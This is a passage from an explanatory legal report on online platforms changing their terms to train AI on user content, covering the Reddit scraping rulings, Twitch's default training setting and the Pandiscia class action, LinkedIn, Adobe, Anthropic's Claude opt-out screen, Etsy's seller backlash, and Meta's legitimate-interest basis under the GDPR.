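Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, and that depended on the section 301 test. Conflict pre-emption is normally a defence, and a defence does not by itself move a case into federal court. Anthropic may therefore still be able to use Alsup's reasoning before the state judge, who has not yet decided whether the company did anything wrong.

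Federal judges in New York have been less receptive than Thompson to claims of unjust enrichment. Barry Sookman (2025), a lawyer who writes about copyright, reports that in December 2025, three months before her decision, one of these judges held that unjust enrichment claims over AI training were pre-empted. Ziff Davis, the publisher that Sinclair had sued, had brought the claims against OpenAI. In July 2026, Reddit lost the same kind of claim against SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search engine that allegedly used the tool to take Reddit's posts from Google's search results.

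| Ruling | Unjust enrichment | Contract ban on scraping | Claims about access |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May and November 2024) | Pre-empted | Pre-empted for copying and selling | Allowed on the second attempt |
| *Reddit v. Anthropic* (March 2026) | Not pre-empted | Not pre-empted | Not pre-empted |
| *Reddit v. SerpApi* (July 2026) | Pre-empted | Not part of the case | Mostly allowed |

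Reddit nevertheless won most of the argument against SerpApi and Perplexity because it had also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose claims are not pre-empted because it is a federal law. The Act forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Judge Paul Engelmayer held that anyone injured by such conduct can sue, even without owning the copyright. Reddit alleged that it lost the licence fee that Perplexity had no reason to pay once it could use SerpApi's tool. It also alleged harm to its reputation, because scraped copies of posts can remain after users delete the originals, and people rely on being able to delete what they write about addiction or mental health.

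The technology in question was Google's SearchGuard, which uses puzzles and other tests to block automated visitors from search results. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that it does not control access, since any human can read the same pages. Engelmayer compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for other visitors. In the OpenAI case, Sookman reports, the judge held that ignoring robots.txt, which only asks crawlers to stay away, does not break this law. Reddit still has to prove its allegations, but these rulings give platforms that want to charge for their users' posts a good reason to put up technical barriers.

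Engelmayer also had to decide whether the copyright owners had authorised the barrier. He relied partly on the rights that users grant in Reddit's user agreement, and held that broad authority was enough, even if nobody had approved SearchGuard in particular. By accepting the terms, a user may therefore have helped Reddit keep Perplexity out, even if she would be glad to let it quote her posts.

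## Twitch and LinkedIn: AI training switched on by default

Reddit sells its users' posts to outside AI companies, and users have no setting to keep their public posts out. Twitch, the livestreaming site, and LinkedIn, the professional network, wanted their users' content for themselves and for their owners, Amazon and Microsoft. Both turned AI training on by default and offered a setting to stop it. Twitch changed its licence on the day it announced the setting, and a streamer sued eight days later. LinkedIn's setting appeared before its privacy policy mentioned training generative AI.

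### What the Twitch setting covers

On 12 August 2026 Twitch's support account announced on X that streamers could opt out of having their channels used to train generative AI across Amazon. Twitch published no formal blog post, according to Hitmarker's *Twitch is using streamer content to train Amazon's AI models by default*. The streaming reporter Zach Bussey had written on 31 July that such a plan was coming. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* reported that the opt-out switch was at the bottom of the security settings page.

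*Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), from LiveReacting, which sells streaming software, covers Twitch's help pages. If the setting is on, Amazon may train AI on a channel's live streams, recordings and clips, their chat, and the text and pictures on the channel page. Twitch gives the example that a streamer's audio might help improve the speech-to-text models used for captions on Twitch and elsewhere at Amazon.

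Turning the setting off doesn't stop Twitch's other uses of AI, including recommendations, captions and AutoMod, which filters abusive chat. Twitch says AutoMod and captions process a stream without keeping it to train generative AI. It also argues, in a passage quoted by Insider Gaming, that switching safety tools off for one person would make everyone else less safe. The distinction is reasonable, since a chat filter would work poorly if it ignored some channels.

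The opt-out applies only to "future training", and Twitch describes no way to withdraw material from a model that Amazon has already trained. Twitch's assurance also covers only models "developed by Amazon", although the licence lets Twitch pass its rights on to others.

The rule on chat is odder, because the channel's setting decides whether Amazon can train on a viewer's messages. A viewer who has switched training off on her own account can still contribute to the training data by typing in a friend's chat, if the friend's channel allows it. Unlike Sean Hughes in the Photobucket case, who had never accepted any terms, she has accepted Twitch's and so has given it some licence over what she types. But Twitch leaves the choice about training to the streamer.

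On 20 August the Dutch data-protection authority advised Twitch users to turn the setting off. In its statement, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Twitch wants your content for Amazon AI training* (2026), it said that streams reveal people's faces, voices and names, and often their bedrooms, and that users lose control of this data once it is in Amazon's AI systems. MLex's *Twitch users shouldn't share data for Amazon AI training, Dutch watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the regulator called the plan "very risky". This was advice to users, not a finding that Twitch or Amazon had broken the law.

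### "Nobody would opt in"

Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, took questions on a live stream on 12 August, the day of the announcement. Asked why Twitch had not left the setting off by default, he said, "If it was opt in, nobody would opt in."

Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams* reports the rest of his defence. He argued that almost every service has such training on by default, that Twitch is unusual in letting people refuse, and that opting out would not make a channel harder to find. He also thought it reasonable to assume that other AI companies were already training on public content, with or without permission. Within hours, nearly 14,000 people had upvoted a comment on Twitch's support forum demanding an opt-in.

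Minton has a point about the competition. Google trains on YouTube videos and Meta on Instagram posts, and Engadget notes that neither offers an opt-out. The best counter-example is YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* setting, which lets creators allow outside AI companies to train on their videos and is off by default, but it does not restrict Google itself.

His frankness could still cause problems for Twitch. It does not undo anyone's acceptance, because a contract term can bind users who dislike it. But deception under Section 5 must concern something that matters to consumers, and his statement that nobody would agree if asked is good evidence that this term does. The remark also rules out any claim that the default reflects what users want.

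Minton has given two answers about past training. At an event in April 2024, when he was Twitch's chief monetisation officer, an interviewer asked whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models. "Yeah, for sure," he replied, adding that this was prototyping and not on a production scale. In August 2026, when users asked whether their streams had already been used for training, he said he didn't know what Amazon had and hadn't used. Both answers could be true, since he could have known about the prototypes in 2024 and nothing about later models. But neither gives streamers an account of what happened in the intervening two years.

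### What changed on 12 August

Twitch edited two documents that day. It added to its privacy notice that it may use people's information to improve its technology, including AI, and to develop generative AI models. The previous notice, dated 15 January 2026, had no such wording. The new notice links to an Amazon page on generative AI. LiveReacting found that the page does not mention Twitch or offer an opt-out. When the lawyers preparing the suit tried the link on 20 August, they got an error page.

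The other edit was to the content licence in the terms of service, which was already very broad. In an earlier version, reproduced in Twitch's *Términos de servicio*, users give Twitch an "unrestricted" and "fully sub-licenseable" right to use, adapt and make derivative works from what they stream. But from October 2023 the licence also said, "Twitch can exercise these rights in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services." On 12 August Twitch replaced the last four words with "Twitch and/or its affiliates' business"; the relevant affiliate here is Amazon.

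LiveReacting disputes headlines claiming that Twitch rewrote its terms to take people's streams for AI. It points out that the terms still don't mention AI or model training, and that Twitch has never connected the edit to the new setting. The correction is fair, but it understates the edit's significance. A licence tied to Twitch's own business is poorly suited to training models that Amazon sells to other companies, and the new sentence removes that problem, whatever Twitch's reason for adding it.

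### Pandiscia's four claims

Warren Pandiscia of Connecticut has streamed on Twitch for about ten years, mostly building LEGO sets and playing video games, to just over 900 followers. On 20 August he sued Twitch and Amazon in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of every creator whose content trained Amazon's AI products without consent. The Next Web's *Twitch and Amazon face a class action over livestream AI training* (2026) and PPC Land's *Twitch and Amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed AI training* (2026) both describe his 37-page complaint. Everything in the table is an allegation.

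| Claim | Against | What Pandiscia alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of express contract | Both | The companies used streams for something other than monetising Twitch, and broke two promises in the privacy notice |
| Breach of implied contract | Twitch | By streaming and sharing revenue, creators and Twitch had an unwritten understanding that it would use their content only within the relationship it had disclosed |
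| Unjust enrichment | Both | Amazon got for nothing what others pay for, such as the $60 million a year Google pays Reddit |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Both | The companies captured streams and chat in secret, and the default was likely to deceive people |

The express contract claim looks the most promising because it relies on specific wording. Besides the "monetizing" sentence, Pandiscia cites a promise not to make Twitch's policies materially "less protective" of information already collected unless the people affected consent. This is close to the rule the FTC imposed on Gateway, except that Twitch adopted it voluntarily. He also cites a promise to notify users and let them decline before sharing their information with third parties. Twitch may reply that its owner is not a third party, and that the new privacy wording only spells out what it could already do. eWeek's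 *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default* reports that the notice lets Twitch combine its data with Amazon's and use it to develop both companies' products. This would support the second argument if the passage was there before August.

The implied contract and unjust enrichment claims are weaker. Courts are reluctant to find an unwritten agreement on a subject that a written one covers. For a similar reason, Pandiscia's lawyers plead unjust enrichment only as an alternative. Copyright law may also override both claims, as it did Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against SerpApi.

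The unfair competition claim relies on other laws, including California's wiretapping statute. Pandiscia argues that Amazon is a separate company that intercepted streams and chat in transit, and that everyone in a conversation would have to consent. The chat rule helps him here because Twitch never asks the people typing for consent. But he did not sue under the wiretapping statute itself, so he cannot collect its $5,000 per violation. Under the unfair competition claim, he seeks a court order, similar to the FTC's order against Everalbum, that would make the companies find and delete the data and stop using models derived from it.

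#### Why he did not sue for copyright infringement

Pandiscia's lawyers say the suit has no copyright claim because Twitch streams are not registered with the US Copyright Office. The owner of an American work must register the copyright before suing in the United States. Someone who registers only after the copying has begun usually cannot claim the fixed statutory damages that make these cases worth bringing.

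He could still register some recordings and sue for his actual losses, so the lack of registration is not an absolute barrier. But the losses of one streamer with 900 followers would be small and hard to prove, and a class action by millions of creators with unregistered streams would be unworkable. Amazon could also argue fair use, which is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract.

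#### Where the case stands

Pandiscia does not know whether Amazon trained on his streams. He names one model, Nova Reel, a video generator that Amazon sells through its cloud service. Amazon has described its training data as partly "proprietary", and he alleges "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge, that this includes Twitch. He does not allege that any model reproduced his work. His best evidence is Minton's 2024 remark, which was about prototypes.

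Three YouTube creators have already brought a similar case against Amazon in Seattle, over Nova Reel. Amazon asked the court to dismiss it because they had not linked their videos to particular datasets, and called their allegations "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. Amazon could make the same argument against Pandiscia, although here its own subsidiary held the videos and one of its executives had confirmed some use of them. The proposed class is also circular, since only Amazon knows whose content it used.

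Neither company had responded by 24 August, and no judge had been assigned. No response or ruling seems to have been made public since. Finet (2026), in *Twitch Streamers Sue Over Alleged Use of Their Content to Train*, expects the companies to argue that creators consented through the general terms, although those terms did not mention AI.

### Does a new clause prove the old one fell short?

Pandiscia's lawyers cite the edits of 12 August as evidence against Twitch. They argue that if the old licence already allowed Amazon to train on streams, Twitch had no need to widen the licence's purpose from monetising Twitch to its affiliates' business. They make the same argument about a new passage that says users who stream are "directing" Twitch to store their content and every individual piece of it. They also argue that an opt-out would be meaningless if the companies already had the right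 to train.

The likely answer to the complaint is that Twitch's new wording only clarified what users had already agreed to. Companies rewrite contracts for many reasons, and a lawyer who expects a dispute will clarify a sentence even if she thinks it is already adequate. The argument about the opt-out is the weakest part of the complaint. A company can let customers refuse something their contract allows, and courts would not help users by treating every opt-out as an admission that the company lacked permission.

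American evidence law may help Twitch too. A plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, because allowing this would discourage repairs. In *Pastor v. State Farm* (2007), a dispute over the wording of a car insurance policy, the Seventh Circuit applied this rule to a rewritten contract. It reasoned that companies would stop clarifying their contracts if every clarification could be used against them. Not every court extends the rule to contracts, and *Pastor* does not bind California courts.

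If the edit proves little, the case depends on the old wording, which supports both sides about equally. Twitch can point to the word "unrestricted" and to the disputed sentence, captured in April by ConductAtlas' *Twitch may monetize User Content license* (2026), which says Twitch "can" exercise its rights to monetise the service. That permits one use without forbidding others. WpStream's *Twitch’s terms of service never mention AI. Read them anyway*, written before the change by another streaming company, also read the licence this way. It argued that "create derivative works" and "fully sub-licenseable" already covered training, and that the absence of any AI clause made the licence stronger.

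Pandiscia can reply that the sentence would then have been pointless, because an unrestricted licence would already let Twitch make money from its service. On this argument, Twitch must have added a purpose to limit the rights to it. Courts prefer readings that give every sentence some effect, and any remaining doubt would probably count against Twitch, as against Reddit, because it wrote the terms. But the older version of the terms had no such sentence. Twitch might have added it in 2023 to reassure users about the licence's purpose, which would favour Pandiscia, or to stop streamers complaining about advertisements on their channels, which would favour Twitch.

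The older version defines "Twitch" as Twitch Interactive "collectively with its affiliates", so users were arguably already licensing their content to Amazon. If that definition was still in force, Twitch could argue that the new reference to affiliates did not extend the licence to anyone new. But the disputed sentence was about the purpose of the licence, and a video generator sold to Amazon's cloud customers is hard to describe as a way of monetising Twitch. A captioning model used on Twitch would fit much more easily. A court could therefore decide that the old licence covered some AI training but not all of it.

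Pandiscia also makes an argument that does not depend on the edit. The licence for streams and recordings ends when the user deletes them or closes the account, with a few exceptions, such as clips made by other people, that do not include training. If Amazon kept deleted recordings in a training dataset, it would be hard to find a licence for that copy under either version, though the clause does not address models already trained on those recordings. The clause does not clearly cover chat, because it refers only to audiovisual works.

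Even if Twitch won completely on the new wording, it would still be unclear whether it could train AI on older streams. Pandiscia alleges that Twitch sent no email and showed no pop-up, so Twitch may struggle to show that users had notice of the new terms. Its privacy notice also still contains the promise about information collected in the past.

### LinkedIn's setting came before its policy

Two years earlier, in September 2024, LinkedIn members found a setting called "Data for Generative AI Improvement" already switched on in their accounts. It allowed LinkedIn and its affiliates to train content-generating models on members' personal data and posts. LinkedIn's privacy policy did not yet describe this use. On 18 September, as news of the setting spread, LinkedIn published a revised policy that did, and its general counsel, Blake Lawit, announced the changes in a blog post. A revised user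 agreement followed on 20 November. As at Twitch, opting out stopped future training but did not undo past training.

LinkedIn had switched the setting on for members in the United Kingdom but not in the European Union or Switzerland, which have very similar data-protection law. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, raised concerns. On 20 September, two days after the policy change, it announced that LinkedIn had suspended training on UK members' data while the two discussed the matter. The regulator had issued no fine or formal order.

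American members had no regulator with comparable powers, and one of them went to court. On 21 January 2025 Alessandro De La Torre, a LinkedIn Premium subscriber, filed a proposed class action in California. He alleged that LinkedIn had disclosed Premium customers' private messages to third parties for AI training, in breach of its contract with them and of a federal law on stored communications. He inferred this largely from the fact that LinkedIn had quietly added the setting and then edited its policy, treating late disclosure as evidence of earlier misconduct, much as Pandiscia does.

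LinkedIn denied the allegation, and De La Torre withdrew the suit nine days after filing it. His lawyers said LinkedIn had shown them that it had not used private messages for training. The suit ended without a ruling, which left open whether LinkedIn had been entitled to train on members' profiles and public posts before it changed its policy. The case shows the risk of reading too much into an amendment. LinkedIn had changed its policy and trained on members' data, but the inference about private messages was wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025) lists LinkedIn among companies that learned from user backlash, and even litigation, to explain their terms more plainly.

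In September 2025 LinkedIn announced that from 3 November it would train AI on the profiles and public posts of members in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, but not on their private messages. It relied on legitimate interest, the same legal ground as Meta, and members again had to opt out. The Dutch regulator urged them to do so, as it would urge Twitch's users the following summer. LinkedIn had suspended the same default in the UK in 2024, and this time it gave more than a month's warning.

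### What the two companies had promised

LinkedIn's user agreement promised members notice of material changes before they took effect and ruled out retroactive changes. Under the older version of Twitch's terms, the company could amend them simply by posting new ones, and anyone who continued to use the site accepted them. Twitch's privacy notice, however, did include a promise about information already collected.

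LinkedIn gave about two months' notice of its new user agreement, more than Twitch gave in its post on X, but LinkedIn's training setting was already on by then. Even a member who read Lawit's post as soon as it appeared could opt out only of future training. Twitch at least published its setting and its new wording on the same day, although Minton said Amazon had been experimenting with Twitch content since 2024.

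Both companies can say that the new wording only described what the old wording allowed. But neither asked users to accept the change before applying it to what they had already posted. For Twitch, that omission may matter more than anything in the licence, because its promise requires the consent of the people affected, and a setting that Twitch turned on for them is weak evidence of that consent.

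## Adobe, Anthropic and Etsy: new terms put to users openly

The design-software company Adobe, the AI company Anthropic and the craft marketplace Etsy showed users their new terms, and users had to accept them, choose a setting or decide whether to stay. Twitch and LinkedIn had instead left users to find a setting that was already on. Users of all three companies that showed their terms complained. Adobe and Etsy rewrote their terms within weeks, while Anthropic moved its deadline but kept the change.

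### Adobe's accept-or-leave screen

In early June 2024, people who opened Photoshop and other Adobe programs met a message asking them to accept updated terms of use. Creative Bloq pointed out that someone with a project due that day had to agree before continuing. According to the blog post *Updated Adobe Terms of Use*, the concept artist Sam Santala found that users could not ask Adobe's support staff about the terms, or uninstall the software, until they agreed.

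Thacker (2024), in *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash*, dates the change to 17 February, four days after FTC staff warned companies about quiet amendments. Most users didn't notice it until Adobe sent the June pop-up, which it called a "routine re-acceptance". They were alarmed to read that Adobe "may access your content through both automated and manual methods". The pop-up did not explain how or why.

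Another clause made this look worse. In a thread on Adobe's forum, *Adobe now requires the Right to Acces your work* (2024), a user quoted a passage that let Adobe's systems analyse content with "techniques such as machine learning" to improve its products. Adobe had launched an image generator, Firefly, the year before, and many customers concluded from the two clauses that Adobe could go through their unpublished work and train Firefly on it. Some feared that this included work covered by non-disclosure agreements, according to Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024).

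Adobe replied on 6 June that it had only meant to be clearer about how it moderates content, which now involved more human reviewers. Its chief strategy officer, Scott Belsky, later said in Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) that it needs access to content for tasks such as making thumbnails and keeping child sexual abuse material off its servers. Adobe also stated that it had never trained Firefly on customers' content. These descriptions of Adobe's practices didn't really answer its customers, who were worried about what the terms would let it do later. A right to analyse content to improve the software is about as vague as the wording in X's 2023 licence.

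Four days after its first explanation, Adobe promised to rewrite the terms. The 18 June version includes the sentence "we will not use your local or cloud content to train generative AI models", with an exception for pictures submitted to Adobe Stock, its stock image marketplace. Belsky conceded in PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024) that "people were justifiably concerned".

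The new promise covers generative AI only. Thacker notes that Adobe still analyses files on its servers by default, to guide product updates and make recommendations. Users can opt out, but not while using beta software or taking part in a voluntary Photoshop improvement programme. Adobe Stock contributors can't opt out of training at all. They receive a bonus for it, but VentureBeat reported that Adobe had not sought their explicit consent first. The exception refers to content "you choose to submit", which poorly describes people who uploaded pictures before Firefly existed, because they had chosen only to sell stock photos.

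Adobe also added plain-English summaries to the terms, with a warning that "only the terms themselves are legally binding". The warning may be effective in contract law, but a misleading summary could still be deceptive under Section 5. The no-training promise is in the binding text.

Adobe could have learned from Zoom. In August 2023 users of the video-meeting service noticed that its terms seemed to allow AI training on their calls, and within days Zoom promised not to do it. Bloomberg Government lists Zoom and Adobe among the companies that have backtracked or clarified their terms after an outcry. Others had to explain themselves in the summer of 2025, including the file-transfer service WeTransfer, which admitted that it had "been unclear".

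To a contract lawyer, Adobe's June screen was good practice. Like Bumble's, it was a click-wrap that blocked people until they accepted. The method works because users can't get round it, and Adobe's customers resented it for the same reason. They were also paying customers. Nover, in *AI is changing the fine print on your favorite services*, recalls the line that people who don't pay for a service are the product, and remarks that Adobe's products aren't cheap.

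Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to Axios. The day before Adobe published its new terms, the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it made subscriptions too hard to cancel.

### Anthropic's preselected setting

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training its chatbot, Claude, on consumers' chats and coding sessions. Until then it had done so only if users sent in feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). heise's *Opt-out required* notes that the earlier policy had set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

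Existing Claude users received an email and saw a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies". ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes the pop-up as having a prominent "Accept" button, a smaller switch for training already set to "On", and a "Not now" option that put off the decision. Users had until 28 September to decide, a deadline Anthropic later extended to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

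The change applied to the free plan and the paid consumer plans, Pro and Max. Anthropic exempted businesses, governments, schools and developers who use Claude through its API. A likely reason is that organisations have confidentiality duties of their own and would have taken their business elsewhere. Payment doesn't explain the exemption, since Pro and Max subscribers pay too.

People who allow training also let Anthropic keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. According to heise, Anthropic's reason is that models take 18 to 24 months to develop and benefit from consistent data. That explains a two-year period better than a five-year one, unless Anthropic plans to use the same chats for several generations of models.

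The original announcement and two Anthropic help pages describe what the setting covers: *Is my data used for model training?* and *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

| Material | Does Anthropic use it for training? |
|---|---|
| New chats and coding sessions | Yes, if the setting is on |
| Chats from before the change | Only if the user resumes them with the setting on |
| Text copied into a chat | Yes, as part of the chat |
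| Files in a connected service such as Google Drive | No, unless the user copies them into the chat |
| "Incognito" chats | No, even if the setting is on |
| Chats the user has deleted | Not in future training |
| Chats that Anthropic flags for safety review | Possibly, for safety models, even if the setting is off |
| Chats the user rates with a thumbs up or down | Possibly, even if the setting is off |

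If users later turn the setting off, Anthropic will not use their stored chats in future training, but those chats remain in the training data for any model it has already trained or started training.

The data Anthropic can train on includes "the entire related conversation", so a person who reopens an old chat to ask one more question seems to hand over everything she typed there while Anthropic was not training on chats. This is the closest the change comes to a retroactive amendment. She could avoid it by starting a new chat, but the rule is easy to miss.

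### A choice, or a move to opt-out?

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the change as giving users "the choice to allow their data to be used". But Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks online services' terms, recorded it as a move from opt-in to opt-out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

In Anthropic's favour, it did not treat silence as agreement, as Photobucket had, because an existing user's chats stayed out of training until that user clicked something. A user who moved the switch to refuse kept the same product and the same 30-day retention. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* said that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically, though it also explained how to disable the option.

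But the training switch was already on, so anyone who pressed the obvious button agreed to training. This was in effect an opt-out default, although users still had to click. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, also describes the new arrangement as use "by default". Before the change, users who did not want Anthropic to train on their chats did not have to do anything, but the new screen asked them to act to keep it that way.

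Wheeler's label is therefore the more accurate one, although her account of the old practice may be slightly off. She writes that Anthropic had trained only on data from people who enabled a setting, whereas MacRumors mentions only the exception for feedback. Under either account, Anthropic did not train on the data of users who took no action. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* goes too far in the other direction by calling the change "quiet", since every existing user had to answer a pop-up about it.

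The screen would probably not meet the definition of consent in the FTC's 1Health order, because Anthropic combined the training choice with acceptance of new terms and preselected the answer it wanted. The order doesn't bind Anthropic, but the company could have met the order's stricter standard fairly easily, with a separate screen and two equal buttons. Minton's remark that nobody would opt in suggests why companies don't do this.

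### Etsy's sellers and the Christmas deadline

Etsy gave its users the longest notice of the three companies, about seven weeks, but gave many of them the least choice. On 26 October 2026 it published terms that take effect on 16 December. *Etsy Expands AI Training Rights Over Seller Content* (Morton, 2026) shows that Etsy's content licence was already perpetual, irrevocable and open to sublicensing. The examples in the older terms were mostly marketplace tasks, such as translating listings or featuring products in advertisements. The new text added that Etsy and its "third party partners and vendors" may use content to "develop, train, test and improve artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies".

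This permission was subject to "any applicable opt-out rights" in the privacy policy. Morton found no general way there for American sellers to keep their listings out of training and continue selling. Sellers in the European Union and the United Kingdom may be able to object to the use of their personal information, but a product design, such as a drawing of a teapot, isn't obviously personal information.

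Sellers feared that AI companies would use their designs to produce imitations. Sataua (2026), in *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out*, reports that Aaron Millard, a Canadian who draws punning greeting cards, deleted a shop with 11,200 sales over eight years. Cognitive Surplus, which sells science-themed stationery, left after 13 years and 67,000 sales. Lang (2026), in *Artists Leave Etsy In Droves Over New AI Training Terms*, notes that closing a shop means giving up years of reviews as well as the holiday trade. Okeke (2026), in *What Etsy sellers must know about new AI training rules*, quotes the webcomic artists Elizabeth Pich and Jonathan Kunz, who called the timing "insidious" because it limited their freedom to decide.

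On 16 November James Ossman, an Etsy vice-president, told sellers that the company used AI to detect fraud, improve search and build tools for shops, and that its practices had not changed. The protests continued, and by 20 November Etsy was promising a revision, according to The Straits Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site’s new AI policy* (2026). It published the revision three days later. Its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, told sellers that Etsy "should've given you more context".

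The revised clause ties training to helping Etsy "provide, operate and improve the Services" and gives examples, including customer support and advertising. Etsy also promises not to train models "designed to replace your creativity or to create copycat versions" of sellers' items. This improves on the October text, but the promise covers only models "designed" for those purposes, and a general image model built for other uses can still imitate a seller's style on request.

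The promise is even weaker for outside companies. Okeke reads it as covering Etsy's partners, but Morton (2026), in *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash*, observes that the sentence about partners describes Etsy's own purpose in working with them and does not expressly restrict what they do. The wording supports her. She also noticed that the revision dropped the reference to opt-out rights. American sellers probably lost little, since they had no evident way to opt out before, but the removal is strange in a revision meant to reassure them.

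Leaving Etsy may not do much to protect work already on the site. A seller who closes her shop before 16 December never comes under the AI clause, but the older licence is irrevocable and covers everything she uploaded. Etsy could argue, as X and Reddit can, that the older wording already allowed training. Ossman's assurance that nothing had changed would support that argument.

Etsy had 5.8 million active sellers in the third quarter, so the departures that newspapers reported can't have cost it much in sales. But they were embarrassing for a company that had been advertising human creativity a month earlier.

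The photo app VSCO made a simpler promise that November, after users complained in May that its terms seemed to allow AI training. According to gen-ai.news' *VSCO Updates Its Policy to Explicitly State It Won’t Train AI* (2026), the new terms rule out using members' photos to train generative AI or machine-learning models. This promise is broader than Adobe's, which covers only generative models, and it has no exception for useful purposes. Etsy would find it hard to make the same promise because its search uses machine learning on listings.

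### What an announcement settles

Open notice makes it hard for someone who clicked through Adobe's or Anthropic's screen to argue that the terms were hidden. The FTC staff's warning about "surreptitious" amendments hardly fits either screen, but it fits Adobe's conduct between February and June better.

Notice also gives people time to object before a change takes effect, which is how Etsy's sellers got a better clause. But the audience may have mattered more than the notice, since Anthropic told its users just as plainly and kept its change. Adobe and Etsy depend on artists, many of whom see generative AI as a threat to their living and have followers who will listen to them.

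Whether users had a real choice depends on what they would lose by refusing, and announcing the new terms does not reduce that loss. Claude's users only had to change a setting. Adobe's customers stood to lose the tools they work with, and Etsy's sellers their shops, weeks before Christmas. American courts rarely strike down a standard contract just because the customer had to take it or leave it. The consequences of refusing matter more under the FTC's unfairness test, where Etsy would argue that its seven weeks' notice gave sellers a chance to avoid any injury. A seller could reply that no amount of notice lets her withdraw pictures she has already licensed permanently.

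A pop-up also reaches only the person with the account. The designer who clicked "accept" to open a client's confidential file did so without involving the client. People paste other people's emails, medical letters and school reports into chatbots, and Anthropic's notice did not go to those other people. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from the user's identity before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive data. The separation protects the account holder, but a friend named in the text has to rely on the filter. Anthropic also encourages users not to process personal data with Claude, which is difficult for anyone who wants help answering an email.

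## Meta in Europe: training on public posts without asking for consent

Unlike Adobe and Anthropic, which asked users to click to accept their new terms, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began training AI models on Europeans' public posts in May 2025 without asking for their consent. Its European users had accepted terms with a broad content licence, but Meta did not rely on that acceptance because it has little legal effect under the European Union's data-protection law.

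### Why accepting the terms is not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, and a content licence is not one of them. Platforms usually consider three of the six: the person consented, the company needs the data to perform its contract with that person, or the company has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override.

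Consent is valid only if it meets four conditions:

- **Freely given.** The person can refuse without suffering for it. A company that won't provide a service unless the customer agrees to some unrelated use of data will struggle to meet this condition.
- **Specific.** The person agrees to a particular purpose, and the company asks separately about separate purposes.
- **Informed.** The person knows who will use the data and why, and that he or she can withdraw consent.
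- **Unambiguous.** The person makes a statement or does something that clearly shows agreement.

The GDPR's preamble says that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that people who entered a German online lottery without unticking a box that allowed tracking cookies had not consented, since nobody could tell whether they had noticed it. Photobucket's emails, which treated silence as agreement, would fail this standard, and so would Anthropic's switch, which was preset to "On".

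Meta once argued that it could use people's data for targeted advertising because its contract with them required this. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in July 2023, in a case Meta had brought against Germany's competition authority. It held that the contract ground covers only data use that is objectively indispensable to the service promised, so mentioning a use in the terms is not enough. It added that users must be free to refuse a particular use of their data without giving up the whole service, though the company can, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for a version without that use.

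By then Meta had already moved to legitimate interest, and the court rejected that for advertising too. In October 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national regulators, told the Irish regulator to ban Meta from using either ground for behavioural advertising. Meta challenged the decision and lost in the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, on 9 December 2026. According to the General Court's *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Meta had not shown that it couldn't achieve its aims by less intrusive means, and users could not reasonably have expected this use of their data without their consent. Meta can still appeal on points of law.

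AI training would be even harder to describe as indispensable to Facebook, which ran for years without it. Meta could have asked for consent but chose to rely on legitimate interest, the legal ground on which it had just lost over advertising.

### The three-step test and the Board's opinion

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to pass a three-step test. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that purpose, and people's interests and rights must not override it. The GDPR also lets people object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

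The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta across the EU because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB how the test applies to AI models. The EDPB answered on 17 December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

The Board accepted that building a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, provided the company states the interest precisely and it is not speculative. To assess necessity, regulators should check whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the amount of personal data is proportionate.

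In the final balancing, much depends on what people could reasonably expect. The Board listed relevant facts, including whether the data was public, how the person was connected to the company, what the privacy settings allowed, and whether the person knew the data was online. A company can tip the balance in its favour by reducing the effect on people, but measures that the GDPR already requires do not count.

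The opinion gave regulators criteria for deciding each case and did not rule on Meta's plan. It also covered models that a company has trained unlawfully, where the Board was more lenient than the FTC, which had made Everalbum delete its models. The Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running a model if nobody could realistically extract personal data from it, so the unlawful training should not affect its later use. This is difficult to prove, because the chance of extracting anyone's data, even by accident, must be insignificant. A company that proved it could face penalties for the training and still keep the model.

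### From the 2024 pause to the 2025 restart

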